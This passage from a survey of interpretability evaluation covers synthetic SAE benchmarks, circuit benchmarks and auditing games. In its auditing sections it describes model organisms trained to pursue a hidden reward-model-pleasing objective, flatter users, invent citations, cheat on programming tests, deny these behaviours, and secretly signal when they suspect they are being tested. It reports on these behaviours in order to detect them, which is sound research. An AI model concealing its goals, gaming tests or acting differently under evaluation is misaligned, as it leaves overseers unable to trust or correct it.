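Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well must have found the right features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, with an average of 20 active per input. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true feature count and sparsity, which a researcher working on a real model would not know.

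They compared four SAE designs. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch, so the number kept can vary between inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary, such as the first 128 latents and the first 512, to each reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

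When every feature fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Shi and colleagues report 0.03% for Matryoshka, which is one feature. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the second experiment, the firing rates had a long tail, as they seem to in real models. The most common features fired on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. Explained variance was 0.71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

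The low percentages give every feature equal weight, regardless of how often it fires. With this distribution of firing rates, the most frequent 7 to 9% of features account for between 50% and 60% of all firings. An SAE that recovered exactly those features would therefore capture a lot about a typical input but almost nothing about the rare features. Explained variance does not reveal this gap, which is serious for anyone hoping to find unusual concepts.

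Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They call its success an artifact of the simplified setup and do not recommend TopK on this evidence, because TopK SAEs had no similar advantage over versions with randomly fixed parts on a real language model.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench as a larger and more realistic test that different teams could share. Earlier synthetic datasets were often tiny. For example, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran most of their synthetic experiments with 16 features in 8 dimensions. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at once. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 hierarchical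 trees, in which siblings never fire together and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. Firing rates range from 0.05% to 40%, and features are weakly correlated across the whole set.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, and results for most designs hardly vary between random seeds. Chanin has since used the benchmark to check the proxy scores that researchers rely on for real models.

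No SAE in the original comparison came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, peaking at about 0.88, and the best MCC, despite poor reconstruction. Logistic regression probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The two averages may cover slightly different features, because the SAE score uses whichever feature each latent matches best. Neither average measures performance on the thousands of features that no latent represents.

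Most of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 seems to come from SAE training failing to find better encoder weights. Each logistic classifier makes its decision in much the same way as a latent in an ordinary SAE, with one set of weights, a bias and a threshold, so encoder weights that would score about 0.97 exist. O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder with one linear step and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every possible sparse combination of features, even when a better algorithm could, but that limit does not seem to explain most of the gap.

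### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions on SynthSAEBench but poor MCC and F1. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. An ordinary encoder calculates all its latents at once from the original activation, while a Matching Pursuit encoder selects them one at a time. It finds the dictionary direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, called the residual. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that each step reduces the residual, so an extra latent improves the reconstruction whether or not its feature was active.

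The three features from the earlier example show how this can go wrong even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose features 1 and 2 fire with strengths 1 and 2, so the activation is $(1, 2)$. Its projections onto the three feature directions are 1, 2 and 2.2. Matching Pursuit selects feature 3, which did not fire, and subtracts $2.2\,(0.6, 0.8)$, leaving a residual of $(-0.32,\ 0.24)$. It then selects feature 2, with a value of 0.24. The reconstruction misses only 2% of the activation's squared length, although one of its two latents is wrong and the other has about an eighth of its true strength.

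An encoder that measured all three directions once and kept the two largest values would also select features 3 and 2. But it would give them values of 2.2 and 2, which count their overlap twice and leave a squared error equal to 64% of the activation's squared length. During training, this error would push the SAE towards different weights. Matching Pursuit corrects most of the error by adjusting the later values, so training to minimise reconstruction error does much less to discourage the wrong latent.

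This also explains why more superposition can help Matching Pursuit's reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same. Explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. With more overlap, some direction in the dictionary is more likely to fit any given residual by chance. Among 4,096 random directions, the closest to a random residual has a cosine similarity of about 0.24 in 256 dimensions, but only about 0.10 in 1,536. Subtracting it removes nearly 6% of the residual's squared length in 256 dimensions and about 1% in 1,536.

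On a language model, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction. They could not have varied the amount of superposition or checked the latents against the true features.

Costa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Matching Pursuit using a different generator. They built a tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Concepts on different levels had perpendicular directions, while those on the same level could overlap. When the overlap was low, Matching Pursuit was the only one of four designs to recover the relationships both within and between levels. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs distorted the relationships between siblings. When the overlap was high, Matching Pursuit deteriorated too. The two studies are compatible because a small dictionary with little overlap leaves few chances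 for accidental matches.

### Comparing the two rankings

Matryoshka SAEs also did well in one study and badly in another. They were among the worst designs in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, and the best at recovering features on SynthSAEBench. The two studies differed in many ways:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
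| Relationships between features | None | Hierarchy and correlation |
| Latents per SAE | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| L0 of the SAEs | 20 | 15 to 45 |
| Main measures | Share of features with a match above 0.8 | Mean one-to-one similarity, and F1 averaged over latents |
| Plain TopK included | Yes, and it came first | No |

The hierarchy could help explain the reversal, because Matryoshka SAEs are meant to separate general concepts from specific ones, but the change of generator cannot explain it by itself. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench data, and Matryoshka still came last. With $k$ set to 20, the average best match was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. With $k$ set to 100, it was 0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.83 for TopK.

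Training details may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents hardly ever fired when L0 was low, and they added a training term for Matryoshka SAEs that reduced this problem and improved the scores. The measures also differ, since best matching can use the same latent repeatedly, while MCC uses each latent only once. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so the two studies do not establish whether Matryoshka is a good design. Shi and colleagues also warn against treating the percentages from the two studies as estimates of the same recovery rate.

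The ranking of SAEs within SynthSAEBench is fairly stable across settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength and pattern of the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of feature strengths and the depth of the hierarchy. Matryoshka generally stayed ahead on MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction, but the basic SAE with a sparsity penalty had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely. These experiments are less useful for explaining the disagreement with Korznikov and colleagues, because every SAE still had 4,096 latents and was trained with the same team's procedure.

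### The minimum-test argument

The main objection to synthetic benchmarks is that their designers have to guess what real activations are like. Even if features are linear, as SynthSAEBench assumes, nobody knows how many of them a model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they cannot set these values from a real model, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

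SynthSAEBench argues that its benchmark is a minimum test, because an SAE that fails even when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. This answers people who blame SAEs' poor results on language models entirely on nonlinear features.

This argument only works if the synthetic task is no harder than the real one. Linearity makes the synthetic task easier, but other settings may make it harder. In a later blog post, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin writes that the team deliberately made SynthSAEBench difficult by including hierarchy, correlation and superposition. If a real model had less of these, an SAE could do badly on the benchmark but better on the model.

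Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much features overlap by taking each feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging the results. The average for SynthSAEBench is about 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. That estimate seems reasonable, although it assumes that the directions are spread out roughly at random. The same calculation for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions gives about 0.36. A model with over 2,000 dimensions would need an astronomical number of randomly spread features to reach that average.

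A result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, supports the same conclusion. O'Neill and colleagues explain that recovering $K$ active features out of $N$ takes on the order of $K \ln(N/K)$ dimensions, even when the feature directions are already known. This is about 210 for SynthSAEBench, well below its 768 dimensions, and about 100 for the other generator, the same as its number of dimensions. The comparison is rough because the theory leaves out a constant factor.

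Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder than theirs, because their features fire independently. The calculations above cast doubt on this, because although real features probably have more complex relationships, the directions of the synthetic features may overlap much more. TopK's 99.9% shows that the task was possible when all features fired equally often, so the other designs failed at something achievable. But this does not show that those designs would recover even fewer features in a language model.

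The width of the SAE causes a similar problem. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, some latents are likely to mix several features, because this reduces the reconstruction error. Chanin trained a decoder of that width using the true feature strengths, which amounts to giving it a perfect encoder, and its MCC was about 0.87. The best original SAE scored 0.78, which is closer to this practical limit than to a perfect score of 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing as part of the problem to solve, since SAEs for real models probably mix features too. That is a fair goal, but the benchmark's ratio of features to latents is also a guess.

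The argument also applies only to methods that assume linear features, because a method designed for curved features might do badly on SynthSAEBench and still work well on a network that has them.

Passing a minimum test proves less than failing one, so evidence that the results carry over has to come from real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns already seen in real models. For instance, Matryoshka SAEs score well on SAEBench but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly, and supervised classifiers outperform SAEs. These similarities make the benchmark more credible, but the team knew about the patterns beforehand. Predicting a new result on synthetic data and then confirming it on a language model would be a stronger test.

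The first attempt at something similar has been inconclusive. Chanin had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, propose and test changes to the SAE with little supervision. Within a few days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised classifiers, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. SAEs can therefore do better on this kind of data than the original designs did. On language models, however, Chanin could not show a clear improvement, partly because the available scores were so noisy. One of the most promising changes, an encoder that refines its latents over several steps, seemed to fail there at the setting that had worked on synthetic data. Chanin suspects that many of the gains are specific to this synthetic model and plans to build others with different properties.

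## Trained networks with a known mechanism or planted behaviour

The true structure of synthetic activations is fully known, but no network uses them. Researchers can get closer to a real model by using a trained network and ensuring they know something about it in advance. They might fix the algorithm the network follows, choose a task whose intermediate steps are known, or train a hidden behaviour into a language model and see who can find it. With any of these methods, they know the true structure of only part of the network.

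### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, gives researchers the most complete knowledge of a network's mechanism, because it builds the network from a known program. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer (the standard language model architecture) can do, and Tracr calculates weights that carry it out. For example, one program reports what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter x. In the compiled network, one part marks each token as x or not x, and an attention head averages the marks.

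Ordinary training would not produce the weights of a Tracr network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the network's weights and activations are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its activation space. A method could do well by finding the nonzero weights and activations, which would not help it on a language model.

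### Training a network to follow a circuit

InterpBench keeps the Tracr programs but trains new networks to follow them. The training uses interchange interventions, the kind of matched change that Méloux and colleagues used to test algorithms against a network. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace one component's activation with its value on another input, the source. They make the same swap in the program. An earlier procedure, interchange intervention training, trains the network so that its output after the swap matches the program's.

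That does not guarantee the intended circuit. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$ and the network adds the outputs of three components. Component A, which is supposed to be the whole circuit, computes $3x + 2$, while B computes $x$ and C computes $-x$. On a base input of 1, the network outputs $5 + 1 - 1 = 5$. Swapping in A's value for a source input of 4 gives 14, as in the program. Swapping in only B's value gives $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$, although B is not supposed to affect the output.

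Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty for components outside the circuit:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} .$$

The first term penalises wrong answers without an intervention, and the second penalises disagreement with the program after a swap inside the circuit. The third penalises any departure from the correct answer after a swap outside the circuit. The weight $w$ lies between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Training continues until the network passes every swap test of both kinds on validation data.

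To check the result, Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping each component changed the output. Swapping components outside the circuit often changed it in networks trained the earlier way, but rarely in the strictly trained ones. Replacing activations with their averages gave similar results, but setting them to zero showed some effect from components outside the circuit even in the strictly trained networks. One likely reason is that the penalty still allows a component to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. Many researchers distrust zeroing anyway, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

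InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the name-completion circuit ("When Mary and John went to the store..."). Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits on the 16 main networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what components it can switch off. An earlier comparison on circuits worked out by hand had not shown which of the two was better.

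The training procedure may have influenced this ranking. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because training continued until the networks scored perfectly on every swap test. ACDC doesn't use gradients. However, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a more careful gradient method, had results statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

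Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench as a minimum test for interpretability methods, an argument similar to the one made for SynthSAEBench. The argument has the same weakness here, because tiny gradients may make InterpBench's networks harder for some methods to interpret than ordinary networks. Each network also performs only one task, so it has too few features to test SAEs meaningfully.

### Known variables in ordinary models

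Board games provide labels without any special training procedure. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, trained SAEs on language models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The moves determine the board, so software can label every position with properties such as "there is a knight on f3". They used two scores. Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best predicts each property, averaged over all properties. The other score measures how well the whole board can be reconstructed from the latents that indicate a property with high precision. SAEs did worse than linear probes trained on the labels.

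These labels are exact and take almost no effort to produce. But like other concepts chosen in advance, they may not match the model's own features, which could be combinations of squares or threats. The scores also measure only whether latents match the board, not whether the model uses them to choose moves.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied name completion in GPT-2 Small, a task that was already fairly well understood. Each sentence has a few known attributes, such as which name is repeated and which name comes first. The researchers built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute, estimated by averaging the activations of sentences that share the value. This dictionary approximated the activations well and allowed precise changes to the model's answers,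 so it showed what a good dictionary could achieve. SAEs found interpretable features for the task but were worse at controlling the model. The comparison is fair only if the model uses the chosen attributes, although the successful interventions suggest that they are close to the ones it uses.

### MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of test into a shared benchmark with public leaderboards. Its main tasks are name completion, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The first two are standard in interpretability research, and Mueller and colleagues chose the others because they had received little or no attention. One track scores circuits, and the other scores methods for locating a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The second track also includes an extra task about facts, such as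 which country a city is in.

To score a circuit, MIB replaces everything outside it with activations from an altered input that has a different answer. It then measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the altered one, using the difference $m$ between their logits (the model's raw scores). Faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})} .$$

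If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −4 when every component has been replaced and 2 for the circuit, then $f = 6/8 = 0.75$. MIB calculates $f$ for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, so that a method can't benefit from a convenient choice of size. One score, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve of $f$ against circuit size and 1, and lower is better. Random circuits score about 0.7, and the best methods score 0.03 or less on name completion. The other score is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. It reached 3.2 for one method on Gemma-2-2B, so some circuits favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the full model did.

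Neither score compares the circuit with a correct one, because none is known for these models. *MIB* therefore includes one network with a known circuit, built in the style of InterpBench, and the methods rank differently on it. An attribution method that replaces activations with averages separated that network's true connections from false ones almost as well as the best method, scoring 0.78 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect. On GPT-2, its circuit-model distance was 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the method that scored 0.81. Testing each connection individually was among the best approaches on GPT-2 but scored 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 of random circuits. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may partly explain its low score. With only one known circuit, it is hard to say which ranking to trust.

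For the second track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its variables in the activations. Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25, and they replace the supposed carry variable with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they have found the right variable, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Distributed alignment search did best overall. It learns directions by training them on this kind of swap, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods without such supervision. SAE latents were generally no better than individual neurons. No method reliably located the carry variable. Results were at chance on Gemma-2-2B, and the best layer on Llama-3.1-8B reached only 65%. The score can't show whether the methods failed or the models add numbers without a carry variable.

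Researchers upload their circuits or variable-locating functions, and the leaderboard computes the final scores on a hidden test set. For name completion, the hidden sentences use names and objects that don't occur in the public data, which should expose methods that have fitted particular words. The hidden set for the simple multiple-choice task has only 50 questions, so each one is worth two percentage points. Testing on hidden data also cannot show whether the model uses the proposed algorithm.

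In a 2025 competition on MIB, two methods using nonlinear functions raised the average score for locating a city's continent in Llama-3.1-8B from 75% to 83% and 84%, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). But a flexible enough function can compute a variable that the model never computed and still pass the swap test. Arad and colleagues call for more controls before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model.

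### Auditing games

Another approach is to train a network to show a chosen behaviour without specifying how it produces that behaviour. Researchers call such a network a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. They know which behaviour they planted and test whether someone else can discover it.

In a blind auditing game published in 2025, four teams investigated a language model without knowing its hidden objective. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, the systems that rate answers during training. Three teams found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but because the teams used several kinds of tools, including SAEs, it gives little evidence of how much any one tool contributed.

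Games with human players are also hard to repeat. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that auditors can't play again once they know the answer, and that experts are scarce and vary in skill. Anthropic replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined many agents' findings solved it in 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for training data were key to winning. But it had developed the agents on the same game, so these rates may not apply to other models.

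### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *AuditBench* to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour, giving four models per behaviour.

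An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talks to each model and has one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. All three were black-box tools, which use only the model's text. In each, a helper model writes many different prompts, and the tool returns all the replies at once. White-box tools, which use weights or activations, did worse. On the easiest quarter of the models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models with the stronger training, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by almost four points.

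SAEs gave little benefit overall. They helped most on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it. Two of the black-box tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model. This model was also one of the 12 that the team had used while developing its tools.

A tool can score low on AuditBench even if it detects something relevant, because the agent using it may not follow up. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE latents pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with a particular agent, which is useful to people who plan to run such audits but less useful for learning what information the tool can extract from the activations.

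### How the training recipe changes the result

AuditBench's results depended heavily on how the team trained its models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Part of this difference could arise because some models display their behaviour more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless traits in two small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training recipes and adjusted each one so that the models showed a given trait about equally often on relevant prompts.

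Large differences remained. The activation oracle, one of the methods tested, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success varied widely between recipes for the same trait, and the ranking of the recipes changed from one trait to another. Shuffling the training data hardly changed the scores, so the differences are unlikely to be random noise. Changing the source of the training data did affect the scores, even when the trait, recipe and strength stayed the same.

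Most model organisms get their behaviour in a short, separate round of training after the rest of training is finished. In one recipe meant to be more realistic, Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the trait into the original data for a late stage of training, in which the model learns to prefer some answers over others. The resulting models were almost always the hardest or second hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering.

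Distillation, in which a fresh model is trained on another model's answers, had an even larger effect. Activation oracles identified the trait 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training text is stylistically odd and leaves traces that make the trait easy to find. A student trained only on ordinary-looking answers would not pick up those traces.

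Diluting the training data with unrelated text had no consistent effect on how easily planted traits were found, although earlier work had recommended it to make them harder to find. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, dilution clearly lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

The models had only about a billion parameters and the traits were trivial, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems. But the study gives good reason to doubt any ranking of methods based on a single recipe. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several recipes, use distilled models as hard cases and report how often each model displays its trait.

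### Gains over simply asking

When an auditor succeeds with a white-box tool, the tool may not be the reason, because the model might have revealed its behaviour to anyone who asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around this problem. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Each copy follows its own randomly chosen rule based on one to four of the fields.

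The models also differ in how they were trained to explain their decisions. A third learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give confident explanations based on irrelevant fields, and a third received no training in explanation. An AI agent sees ten decisions, sometimes with one tool's output for the same ten inputs. It writes down a rule, which a second model applies to 90 new inputs.

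Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. With the best possible use of the information, the gain in accuracy from having $W$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} .$$

$I$ is the information that $W$ carries about the decision beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input provide. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the model's complete rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

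The average accuracies on new inputs were:

| Information given with the ten examples | No explanation training | Honest explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE latents with descriptions | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
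| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

When the models were honest, asking them worked best. Otherwise only gradient methods helped, especially relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the decision. The final accuracies greatly understate how well relevance patching identified the right fields, because the agent also had to work out exact thresholds from only ten examples.

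A simple program did about as well as simple gradients without using the model's activations or explanations. It was given the rule's form, a small decision tree, then found trees that fit the ten examples and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, and in the misleading condition it almost matched relevance patching. An auditor of a real model would not know the form of the rule, but the comparison shows that the agent could have got more from the examples alone.

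### Turning activations into words

Interpretability methods that produce descriptions in words are particularly easy to overrate, because activations contain a great deal of information about the prompt. Suppose a model is given the prompt "The capital of France is" and an activation oracle reports that the model's activations represent Paris. The oracle might have detected the model's answer, or it might have recovered the prompt from the activations and completed it from its own knowledge, and it would get full marks either way.

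*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether a model that describes another model's activations needs those activations. On some tasks used in earlier evaluations, the descriptions added nothing to what the describing model could get from the input text, so those tasks can't show that a method reads the other model's reasoning.

Pando avoids the problem because its rules are random, so the input gives no clue about which fields matter. It didn't test activation oracles, but it included the logit lens, a simpler method that translates activations into likely next words. Zhong and colleagues measured how strongly the logit lens's output pointed to each field. The field's identity explained 47% of the variation, and whether the model's rule used the field explained only another 2%, so the output mostly reflected the prompt. For relevance patching,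 the figures were 3% and 56%.

A trait that is the same in every conversation provides only one answer per model. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model whose answer changes from prompt to prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its reply whenever it believes someone is testing it, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether interpretability methods could predict the symbol from earlier activations. They built every method on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol means.

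Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random prompt with the symbol above a random prompt without it, so chance is 0.5. At the best position in the text, the best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the best version of the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, reached 0.72. Activation oracles reached 0.63. On one of the four sets, all three were close to chance.

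Donnelly and colleagues also gave the original model, without the oracle's special training, the same question and activations. The median AUC fell to 0.36. An AUC that far below 0.5 still carries information, because reversing every answer turns 0.36 into 0.64, slightly above the oracle's score. The training may have corrected the direction of the answers more than it extracted anything new, although nobody could know to reverse them without labels. With its best question format and layer, the original model reached 0.58, and Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the oracle adds little.

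The wording of the prompts can reveal the answer here too. In one set, every prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. Donnelly and colleagues therefore discount scores at the start of those prompts.

The symbol is also an imperfect label for whether the model recognises a test. The trained model used it on nearly all questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. The original model had commented on the suspicious intent of such requests in 14% of cases. On one set of agentic tasks, the symbol almost never appeared, even when the instructions identified the task as a test. If the model sometimes recognises a test without using the symbol, a perfect detector of that recognition would be marked wrong in those cases.

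### What one planted fact leaves unknown

Planting a behaviour lets researchers measure how often a method finds it, but not how often the method's other findings are false. Suppose an auditor of an AuditBench model reports the planted flattery along with nine other traits. The auditor gets full credit for the flattery, and nobody knows how many of the other nine traits are real. Some may be, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. A method that produces many plausible guesses could therefore do well on such a benchmark and still waste most of an auditor's time on an unfamiliar model.

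Known circuits have a similar limit. InterpBench shows which connections matter for its task, but only on the kind of input used in training. MIB's variables are a tiny part of what the activations contain, as are the first letters in the absorption test.

### Planted and natural structure

Planted behaviours may also take a different form from natural ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that the weight changes from this kind of training are so concentrated that keeping only the main direction of change in each weight matrix isolates the planted behaviour. A trait that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. Szablewski and colleagues also got most of their strongest results by comparing the trained model with an earlier version, and a trait that arose naturally may have no clean "before" version.

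These differences make planted behaviours easier to find, so Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail on Pando are unlikely to work in real audits. That seems right for methods that examine how the model reaches its decision, but it is less convincing for SAEs. Pando and AuditBench both used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the models before anyone planted a behaviour in them. There is no reason to expect such an SAE to contain a latent for an arbitrary new rule about buying cars, but it might contain one for a trait the model already had. Retraining the SAEs on the altered models would help show whether a failure comes from the method or from a mismatch between the SAE and the altered model.

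Some evidence suggests that methods that find planted behaviours can also find unplanted ones. Anthropic tested an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also found unplanted ones in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But the agent works through conversation, so its success supports using planted behaviours to test black-box auditing more than using them to test methods that read activations.

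## Indirect quality scores on real language models and how reliable they are

Most work on SAEs concerns ordinary language models, which have no planted behaviour and no list of features to compare against, so researchers rely on proxy scores. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues collected eight kinds of score in SAEBench, which has become the standard test suite for SAEs. They applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents each, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

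### How the scores work

The simplest scores measure reconstruction. Besides explained variance, SAEBench reports how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} .$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's prediction loss with the original activation, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is $(2.7 - 12.5)/(2.5 - 12.5) = 0.98$.

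Sparse probing tests whether a human-labelled concept, such as a profession or the language of a text, corresponds to just a few latents. Researchers run labelled texts through the SAE and average each latent's values over each text. They pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, train a probe on those latents alone, and measure its accuracy on new texts. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later addition to SAEBench, sae-probes, has 113 tasks and a more careful procedure for training the probes. Both versions are based on the assumption that a good SAE gives a human concept its own latent.

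Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They find the $N$ latents that matter most to a separate gender probe, set them to zero, and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession. The score is

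$$\text{SCR} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{a^* - a_0} ,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the change, and $a^*$ is the accuracy of a classifier that learned profession without the bias. If the accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.90, SCR is $0.06/0.30 = 0.2$.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. Researchers train one probe per class, remove the $N$ latents that matter most to class $i$, and record how far the accuracy of each probe $j$ falls, from $A_j$ to $A_{i,j}$:

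$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i = j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) .$$

If removing a class's own latents costs its probe 10 percentage points on average and costs the other probes 2, TPP is 0.08.

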